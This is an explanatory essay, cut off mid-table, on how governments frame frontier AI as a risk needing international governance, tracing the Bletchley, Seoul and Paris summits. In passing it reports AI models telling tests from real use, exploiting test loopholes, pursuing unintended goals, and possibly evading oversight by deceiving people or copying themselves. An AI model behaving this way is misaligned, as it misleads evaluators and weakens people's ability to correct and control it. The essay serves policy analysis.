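# How governments present frontier AI as a risk that needs international governance

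## What frontier AI is and how governments argue for international rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those about to match or exceed them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming, translating and answering scientific questions. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Since 2023, many governments have argued at summits and at the United Nations that these models create dangers no country can manage alone, and that international rules are needed quickly. Not every government agrees, and some have changed their positions.

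### Where the term came from, and why its boundary moves

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe complained that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that ministers had let industry set the agenda. A database search in Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023) found older uses in which "frontier" just meant new. China Daily reported in March 2018 on a minister's plans for "frontier AI-related science issues", and Chinese researchers wrote about frontier AI in medicine in 2019.

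So Stilgoe was probably wrong about the phrase but closer to right about its meaning. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the phrase the meaning that governments took up. It applied the phrase to foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but more came from universities and research institutes.

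That definition includes danger, which some of the authors disliked because a regulator would have to judge whether a model was dangerous before knowing whether the rules applied to it. They preferred to define the frontier by capability alone. Later that month, four companies founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement defined frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models, which, taken literally, excludes every existing model. For the summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper defined them as models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced, without mentioning danger.

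The word has had both meanings ever since, and people can easily shift from one to the other. If frontier AI is dangerous by definition, nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous.

Which models count as frontier also changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In its *Data on AI Models*, the research group Epoch AI counts models that ranked in the top ten by training computation when they were released. These tests don't help lawmakers much, because developers need to know before training a model whether the rules will apply to it. Lawmakers have therefore used a proxy, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold, and California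 adopted it in SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

Fixed computation thresholds become outdated as more models cross them and as a given ability takes less computation to achieve. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The UK government paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the computation needed each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth as many in a little over three years, well below California's threshold.

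California's legislators anticipated that the law's definition might become outdated, so from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update it. The law's preamble also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too. A dangerous ability remains dangerous after more advanced models appear, and by then more people in more countries can afford to build a model that has it.

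### What a frame is

Governments have to choose what to stress when they talk about frontier AI. Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the standard account of such choices, defining framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a view of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame, through which American news presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression as atheistic, and recommended American support for the other side.

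Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22 percent chose the same programme when the description was "400 people will die".

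Entman's four elements suggest four questions about each case that follows, from Bletchley to Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. What does the government say the problem is? What does it say causes it? Whom or what does it judge, and by which values? What does it want done? A text may not cover all four, and rivals who sign one together have a motive to avoid discussing causes and blame. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. Calling a claim a frame does not mean that the claim is false.

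The term "frontier AI" may itself frame the policy debate. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, treats it as the central term of the 2023 summit and argues that such terms can shape policy agendas and the enforceability of laws. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos that offer other frames. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone and wants a coordinated international halt or strict limits. The investor Marc Andreessen sees stagnation and regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from present injustice and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The paper concludes that each story narrows the range of policies that seem possible, though it illustrates this effect more than it measures it, because it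 examines only one text per camp.

### The argument in five premises

Stripped down, the governments' case runs like this (the fifth premise is strictly the conclusion):

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. Understanding and safeguards lag behind.
3. The possible harm is severe.
4. The harm, or the competition that makes it likelier, crosses borders.
5. Therefore states should act together and soon.

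Rising capability is the easiest premise to support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models have gone far beyond that since. Good evidence also supports the second premise, the understanding gap. The report found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

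The severity of the risk is harder to establish. California's law treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Much of the evidence shows only that a danger has not been ruled out. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results are a good reason for care, but they don't show that the models have caused harm. The UK government acknowledged in its paper that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Making Science Public quotes, saw no evidence of an existential threat in 2023 and thought talk of one distracted from inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and hiring.

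If the first three premises are true, a government has reason to test models, license developers or make companies liable, but not yet to work with other governments. SB 53, for example, imposes duties on developers without claiming that the harm crosses a border. Its preamble cites a fast-moving frontier, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system). The case for international rules depends on the fourth premise. The Bletchley Declaration's version was that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", a phrase that covers several different reasons.

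The simplest argument for international rules is that harm from frontier AI can cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can use a model far from where a company built it, and that someone who uses it to design a toxin or malware can cause harm anywhere. A state with excellent rules is still exposed to misuse and accidents that begin elsewhere. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations expert advisory body, calls the technology "transboundary in structure and application".

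Competitive pressure would be a problem even if the harm from every AI accident stayed within the country where it happened. Each government might want all governments to be careful, yet fear being the only one that is. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares this to the nuclear race, in which the advantages of being ahead were large enough to tempt states to overlook safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) raises the same concern about governments that remove rules to get ahead, which may set off a race to the bottom.

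Strict rules in one country may push companies to move to a laxer one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to apply a country's rules to the models that people there can use, since companies want access to large markets. This looks workable for models that run on their developers' servers. It fails for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's permission. For those models, the rules in the most permissive country with a capable developer determine what people everywhere can get.

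A fourth reason for international governance is the need for shared evidence. Ho and colleagues propose a commission, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to pool what scientists know about AI's risks and opportunities. This is a sound case for shared science, but it does not by itself lead to shared rules.

The last reason is about fairness more than danger, so it would hold even if the risks turned out to be mild. Most countries build no frontier models but will live with the effects. The United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none.

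These reasons call for different groups of countries. A deal among the few states with leading developers could ease the competitive pressure. Closing off weak links requires the participation of every state where a capable developer might settle, and giving every country a voice means inviting them all. A government that cites all five reasons has not yet specified which countries need to take part.

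One can also grant the fourth premise and doubt the conclusion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that diplomacy is prudent, but raises the problems of sovereignty and of how to enforce worldwide limits on AI without worldwide surveillance. It advises the United States to build working governance at home first, so that it is ready for any narrow opportunities to cooperate. This argument has some merit, because acting together makes it harder to act soon. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours ambitious international institutions but expects them to take years or decades to build. A government that believes capabilities are advancing rapidly therefore has some reason to start alone.

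### Two older ideas behind the hurry

The pace argument is that AI capabilities change faster than rules and institutions, so policy must move quickly. An earlier version is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can steer it easily but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the version policymakers now face the "evidence dilemma".

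People often cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to act early. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing from the precautionary principle that states have an international obligation to act before the science is conclusive. But the dilemma is also a reason to be careful about early rules, because a rule written in ignorance can be both bad and hard to remove. Collingridge himself advised keeping decisions reversible and technologies flexible, which is quite different from acting fast.

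Securitisation theory explains a different kind of haste. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that something people value, such as a state or humanity itself, faces a threat to its existence, and claims the right to break normal rules to defend it. This works only if the audience accepts the claim. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not think success was generally good, because it takes the issue out of ordinary debate.

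Frontier AI partly fits the pattern of a security threat used to justify exceptional measures. Belfield writes that "profound national security concerns" drove the first frontier rules, especially the fear of AI-assisted cyberweapons and biological weapons. Yet those rules mostly required reporting and safety tests, which are ordinary regulation. Export controls on advanced chips come closer to exceptional measures. They also show how security language can work against international rules, because a government that regards AI as a matter of national survival may try to get ahead of its rivals instead of making rules with them.

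### What governments can agree to

International agreements on AI vary in how binding they are. A declaration is a political text that governments endorse at a summit. It creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks only embarrassment. Voluntary commitments, which companies make as well as states, are usually more specific. Outsiders can check whether they are kept, but no court will enforce them. Voluntary commitments can later become legal requirements, however. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, mostly by choice, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish theirs, with civil penalties for violations.

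A scientific panel makes no rules, and its influence depends on who takes part and whether governments trust the result. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations.

A treaty can provide for inspections and penalties, but it binds only the states that ratify it, and many treaties let members leave. Belfield sketches a possible treaty for frontier AI, though governments have not agreed to anything like it. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify each country's domestic rules, and a companion agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would deny advanced chips to countries without certification.

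## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

Britain chose the weakest of these forms. In autumn 2023 its government sought a declaration on the risks of frontier AI from as many leading AI countries as would come to a summit at Bletchley Park, and it secured one that China also endorsed. Six months later in Seoul, a slightly different group of governments, joined by 16 companies, tried to set procedures for dealing with those risks.

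### How Britain made the case

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set out the argument in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that terrorists and criminals could exploit it, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this last risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued for acting anyway, because the consequences would be terrible if humanity did lose control, and because many of the biggest developers were giving the same warning.

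Preparing for an unlikely disaster is sensible, just as buying insurance is. Relying on the developers' word is harder to justify, because a company also advertises its product when it says the product is powerful enough to threaten humanity.

Sunak's answer was "not to rush to regulate", on the grounds that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The same lack of understanding could just as easily justify holding models back until somebody does understand them, and a version of that idea came up at the summit.

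Sunak offered a testing body instead of a law. At the time, only the companies tested their models for danger, and Sunak did not want them "marking their own homework". According to the UK government, the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) was the first state-backed organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. The United States announced its own institute, inside the Commerce Department, on 1 November, as Bloomberg reported in *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023).

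The UK government set out the evidence in a discussion paper on frontier AI, published alongside the speech with a disclaimer that it did not represent official policy. The paper was more cautious than the prime minister. It judged the effect of existing models on the risk from biological weapons to be limited, and noted that studies had not yet checked whether a model would help an attacker more than a web search. It also described the models' help with hacking as limited because they so often made things up, though some skilled attackers were already saving time with them. The paper's best evidence concerned the gap in understanding. Developers could observe what their models did but knew little about the mechanisms inside, safety testing had no established standards, and simple tricks often got past the safeguards.

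The part on loss of control is mostly argument. To take control away from people, an AI system would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against human resistance. The paper cited laboratory examples of systems pursuing goals nobody intended as evidence of the disposition, but it had only early signs of the ability. One was an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model and afterwards agreed with its opinion more often. The paper also described a slower route that Sunak's speech left out, in which people might hand over one decision after another because the machine is cheaper or better, and then find it too difficult to take those decisions back.

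The 2023 paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Some of its reassurances are now out of date, such as its statement that AI agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops.

The paper reserved the phrase "overarching risk" for a loss of trust that would permanently deny people the technology's benefits, rather than for any of these dangers. That choice is hard to reconcile with a list that includes biological weapons, and it probably reflected Britain's wish to look friendly to the industry more than the evidence.

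The discussion paper gave a full part to everyday harms such as disinformation, job losses and biased decisions, but the summit's agenda was narrower. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the meeting to two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Officials argued that other bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7, were already working on the wider harms, and that a focused discussion required a small meeting of about 100 people. Most objections to Bletchley were to the decision to leave out risks that the discussion paper had covered.

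### The Bletchley Declaration, read closely

The Bletchley summit's main diplomatic achievement was the breadth of countries it brought together. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* on 1 November 2023, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand joined in October 2024. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank counted nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, the groups where governments usually discussed AI.

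In the best-known passage of the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The declaration gives no probability or date for such harm, and it does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". Delegates do not seem to have thought that catastrophe was near. According to CSIS, the summit's record of the discussions described current systems as "relatively easily controlled".

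In the Bletchley Declaration, governments cited the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and accelerating investment, and concluded that deepening their understanding of the risks and of possible responses was "especially urgent". The pace argument usually ends in a call for quick policy instead. The preceding paragraph listed fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, among other issues, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". Taken literally, the governments' words promised action on everyday harms and study of catastrophic ones. This difference may be an accident of negotiation, but it fits Sunak's view that understanding had to come before law.

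In one sentence, the governments said that many AI risks are "inherently international" and concluded that they are "best addressed through international cooperation". They did not explain what made the risks international. The British discussion paper had at least mentioned systems built in one country for use in another, and competition that gives companies and countries an incentive to spend too little on safety.

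The declaration's most telling omission is competition. Sunak had mentioned the incentive to build the best models quickest, and the discussion paper had warned of a race to the bottom, but only the reference to investment remains in the declaration. The cause that the governments did name, that capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", blames nobody. Mentioning the race would have meant identifying the competitors, and the two biggest were being asked to endorse the text.

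The declaration also does not cover military uses, models that anyone can download, or limits on what companies may build. Its only dated commitment is to meet again in 2024. It proposes shared science and "respective risk-based policies", and uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" a total of five times. Frontier developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but governments only "encourage" them to be open about how they meet it.

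Participants discussed stronger measures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and that governments should test models while companies were still training them. It also records a proposal to presume models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, and the idea of an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The British chair listed these non-binding suggestions as matters for later summits.

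On the second day, a smaller group backed a more concrete plan, for testing frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU as supporters, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments would develop their own capacity to evaluate models, and companies would support independent testing of their next models. The UK government presented this as a move away from letting companies alone judge safety. The plan was still voluntary, but outsiders could at least ask later whether a particular model had been tested, which is easier to check than anything in the declaration.

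### What China's signature was worth

Sunak's decision to invite China met resistance in the governing Conservative Party. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Sunak urging him to reconsider. The Independent quoted the letter, in which she argued that Beijing treated AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. She also recalled that ministers had removed Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, from Britain's 5G network over similar concerns.

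Sunak defended inviting China by saying that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". That is persuasive if the worry is a careless developer, who could be in Hangzhou as easily as in San Francisco, but less so for meetings where governments share sensitive technical information, a problem some British lawmakers raised.

Britain tried to include China in the Bletchley summit while appearing to exclude it from the senior meeting. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, took part publicly on the first day. Britain described the second day's senior meeting as one for "like-minded" governments and left China off the list, but Wu attended that too. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that the Chinese ministry confirmed his attendance a day later, though he had appeared in neither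 the official handshakes nor the group photograph. China did not back the second day's agreement on testing, and its ministry declined to explain why.

Sunak told reporters that some had said China should not come and others that it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". Truss's prediction could not be tested, because the declaration contains almost nothing that China or anyone else could break. The signature still showed that Beijing and Washington could endorse one description of the danger at a time when, as Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray observed in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), they seemed to agree on very little else. But it did not show that they would accept the same remedies. Wu called for countries to make AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms, according to the South China Morning Post, while many other delegates were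 wary of open models because nobody can withdraw them after release.

Keeping China involved also influenced what the summit discussed. CSIS points out that the talk of misuse was largely about non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. This focus mattered little for biological weapons, since almost every country present had already joined the treaty banning them. But it excluded much of Washington's worry about AI and hacking, which was about China itself, from industrial espionage to the theft of AI companies' secrets. A summit that had raised those concerns would probably have ended without a joint text.

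### Present harms against distant ones

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave the most prominent version of the complaint that Bletchley had its priorities wrong. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, she agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "demand global action". But when a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and about a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

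This stretches the word "existential" a long way, since a ruined life is a far smaller disaster than the end of humanity. The speech's better argument is that these harms were already occurring. The British discussion paper could cite systems already in use as evidence of bias, but its evidence for loss of control consisted of laboratory results and conjecture.

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and large trade union federations, sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes it at length. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They were concerned about harms such as losing a job because of an algorithm, being unfairly profiled for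 a loan by identity or postcode, discredited predictive policing, and authoritarian biometric surveillance.

The letter criticises both the agenda and the guest list. The government had a fair answer on the agenda. Its introduction to the summit had said that the narrow focus was "not to minimise" wider harms, which other forums were already handling. The declaration also covered fairness, privacy and bias, and the chair's summary recorded participants' view that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones.

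That is clearly right in principle, since a government can employ one team on biological weapons and another on hiring algorithms. But ministers' attention is more limited, and the division of labour left a gap because the British list of suitable forums relied heavily on groups to which nine of the countries at Bletchley did not belong. An assurance that the OECD was dealing with bias did not offer much to countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, which were not members.

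Still, a broader agenda might have produced less. Hall and Ray, who wanted future summits to take up present harms, conceded that "nebulous long-term risks" may unite countries better than fractious problems close to home. The letter called for surveillance to be on the agenda, for example, but it is hard to imagine China signing a text that dealt with it honestly. Putting long-term risks first because they are easier to agree on does not imply that present harms matter less.

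The complaint about the guest list is better supported. CSIS reports that most of the civil-society groups in London that week met separately at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley. According to Hall and Ray, non-government participants learned they were going a month or less beforehand, and a British visa took three weeks on average, so few people from poorer countries came except as officials. Britain had offered four preparatory workshops and some question-and-answer sessions on social media, which gave people a way to be heard but not the "equal seat at the table" that the letter had asked for.

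### Did the frame serve the companies?

The letter also said frontier systems were made by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Some versions of this charge are stronger than others.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. His criticism was fair to make of the Frontier Model Forum's original definition, but the British definition mostly fixed the problem by including the best models of the day. It still left out the older and simpler systems that banks, employers and police forces were using.

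CSIS found general scepticism at Bletchley about openly released models, aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. The worry had a sound basis, but it also suited developers who sold access to closed models and would have liked less competition from free ones.

The argument that this framing suited the industry is strongest on remedies. Everything the companies accepted at Bletchley was voluntary, and the host had ruled out early legislation before they arrived. Harris was tougher on this point than Sunak. She said the voluntary promises that the White House had obtained from AI companies were only a first step, because without regulation and strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. If the framing did help the industry, it was probably by making study and self-restraint look like an adequate response to a danger that governments had just called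 potentially catastrophic.

However, the extinction warning that Sunak quoted did not come from companies alone, since hundreds of AI experts had signed it. Presenting frontier AI as a risk also placed special responsibility on a few firms and gave governments a reason to inspect their products, which a firm seeking only to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to want. Hall and Ray took a middle view that seems about right. They thought company influence had pushed the debate towards catastrophic risk, but also that no set of rules was likely to work without the companies' co-operation. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make the claim false.

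The framing had worked, at least for the host. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, Gill judged that Sunak could point to real successes and had withstood the dispute over China, though voters were unlikely to notice.

### What changed in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit's texts, which the Australian government collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are drier than Bletchley's and in places much more precise.

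In the Seoul Declaration, leaders named three "interrelated goals": safety, innovation and inclusivity. Adding innovation reassured governments that feared a focus on safety would slow growth, and adding inclusivity addressed the criticism that Bletchley had ignored poorer countries and ordinary users. The additions also made the agenda less focused, since a government could now subsidise start-ups and call that a contribution to the summit's goals. The Seoul texts also refer to "severe risks" instead of "catastrophic" ones, a term that sounds less frightening and is easier to design a test for.

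Only ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, the same group that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. The declaration includes a pledge to promote "democratic values", a phrase that is missing from the Bletchley text and would have been awkward with China taking part. In an attached Statement of Intent, the same leaders set out to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Their new safety institutes might exchange information about models, monitor incidents and design evaluations together. Within seven months, the idea of an AI safety institute had become the basis for co-operation among a small group of allies and partners.

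Ministers from a larger group signed a separate statement the next day. The signatories included Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. Three Bletchley signatories, Brazil, Ireland and China, did not sign.

| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China | A shared description of frontier risks |
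| Safety-testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and leading companies; not China | A plan for independent testing of new models |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Three goals and a network for safety science |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, one of them Chinese | Published safety frameworks, due by the Paris summit |
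| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; not China | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds, hoped for before the Paris summit |

The Ministerial Statement gives the most specific account of frontier risk that so many governments had yet accepted. It describes two kinds of ability that could make a model severely dangerous. The first is being able to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is being able to evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Where Sunak had talked of superintelligence, the statement lists behaviours that a laboratory could try to measure.

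Hacking is not on the list, although the Bletchley Declaration had listed both cybersecurity and biotechnology among its greatest concerns. The statement gives no reason. Governments may find it easier to condemn biological weapons, which treaties already ban, than cyberattacks, which several of them carry out.

Ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. A threshold settles in advance what counts as too dangerous, so that people don't have to argue about it after a worrying test result. But ministers worded the plan loosely, as "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government called this an important first step towards global standards.

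The companies accepted a firmer deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as preserved in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai signed even though the Chinese government's name does not appear on any of the summit's texts.

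Each company promises to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them, and explains how it chose those thresholds. It decides which safeguards will keep a model below them, and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering all this by the French summit in February 2025.

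On paper, a promise not to build something is remarkable for a commercial firm, but the companies decide when it applies. They set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments only "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model has reached them. They may revise their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. They may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Sunak had not wanted companies to mark their own homework, but the Seoul commitments also let them set the standards, although the safety institutes could now check some of the results.

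### What had arrived by 2026

Governments were slow to carry out their part of the bargain. Their work on thresholds produced an expert survey and a public consultation, which the OECD describes in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. These were sensible first steps, but they fell far short of thresholds agreed by ministers. In the meantime, the only thresholds in use were those that companies had written for themselves.

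The companies did better, mostly at the last minute. The number with published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12 by November, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). That implies only about five had one when the year began, weeks before the Seoul deadline. By March, METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, was examining nine policies that had appeared since its first study of such documents. The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish, though METR's count does not prove that they would have published nothing without it.

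Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that others had joined by February 2025. Twelve is therefore well short of full delivery, even allowing for differences in counting. METR, for instance, left IBM and Samsung out of the nine but noted that both had published similar documents in response to Seoul.

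The frameworks are fairly close to the Seoul text. METR looked for elements it had found in earlier policies, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against the theft of a model's trained parameters, and conditions for halting a release. There is also some sign that companies act on the frameworks, even when this means spending money because a test result is unclear. The developers that added safeguards in 2025, after inconclusive tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all Seoul signatories.

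Bengio and colleagues found that the safeguards' effectiveness was often uncertain, and that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past them about half the time. A company can therefore follow its framework faithfully and still release a model that a determined person can misuse. Under the Seoul commitments, the company decides whether that is tolerable.

When the companies signed, Bengio said their promises would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. California has since passed one such measure, SB 53, though the state legislature acted on its own.

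## The Paris summit, 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The hosts had moved the subject from the dangers of frontier AI to the uses of AI in general. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by then, and many had done so, but according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, none presented their frameworks at the event and they showed off new products instead.

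### From safety to action

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, explained why in a podcast interview that Neuillé (2025) quotes in *From Safety To Action*. She thought the word "safety" drew attention to risks and so tended to "prevent people from being on the front foot". After two summits, she also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". This was a fair criticism of the Bletchley summit, where the only commitment with a date was to meet again.

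The meeting was also much bigger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with a limit of 100 people at Bletchley, according to CSIS. Working groups prepared five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the aims of each group. For example, the public-interest group was to build open infrastructure that anyone could use, and the future-of-work group was to promote AI that raised both productivity and well-being.

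The risks of frontier AI, which had filled the whole agenda at Bletchley in 2023, were part of just one of the five themes in Paris, trust. In its press kit, the French government called safety and security "central to trust" and planned work on cybersecurity, malicious use, manipulated information and discrimination, along with a review of the companies' voluntary commitments. Its description of the theme doesn't mention loss of control. France had not abandoned the topic altogether. A week before the summit, it announced INESIA, its own equivalent of an AI safety institute.

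The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* warns of "excessive concentration" of the AI market in the hands of a few private companies, and of a growing digital divide. It also cites forecasts that the industry would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. Its proposed remedies include shared datasets, open-source tools and low-carbon power. This account assigns blame more readily than Bletchley's, which attributed the danger to capabilities nobody fully understood. It was also bound to be less comfortable for the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

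France had commercial reasons to prefer this agenda. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and boasted that France had so much nuclear power that it could "plug, baby, plug" instead of "drill, baby, drill". Neuillé recalls that France, Germany and Italy had earlier tried to loosen the EU's AI Act, amid arguments that the law could put the French developer Mistral AI out of business. Critics of Bletchley had asked whether talk of catastrophe served the industry. There is at least as much reason to suspect that the Paris agenda did, because the host was raising money for its own AI industry.

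### The statement beside Bletchley's

The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. That is about twice as many signatories as had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Other counts of the Paris signatories differ by a few.

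| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No scale of harm |
| Urgency | Understanding the risks is "especially urgent" | "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" |
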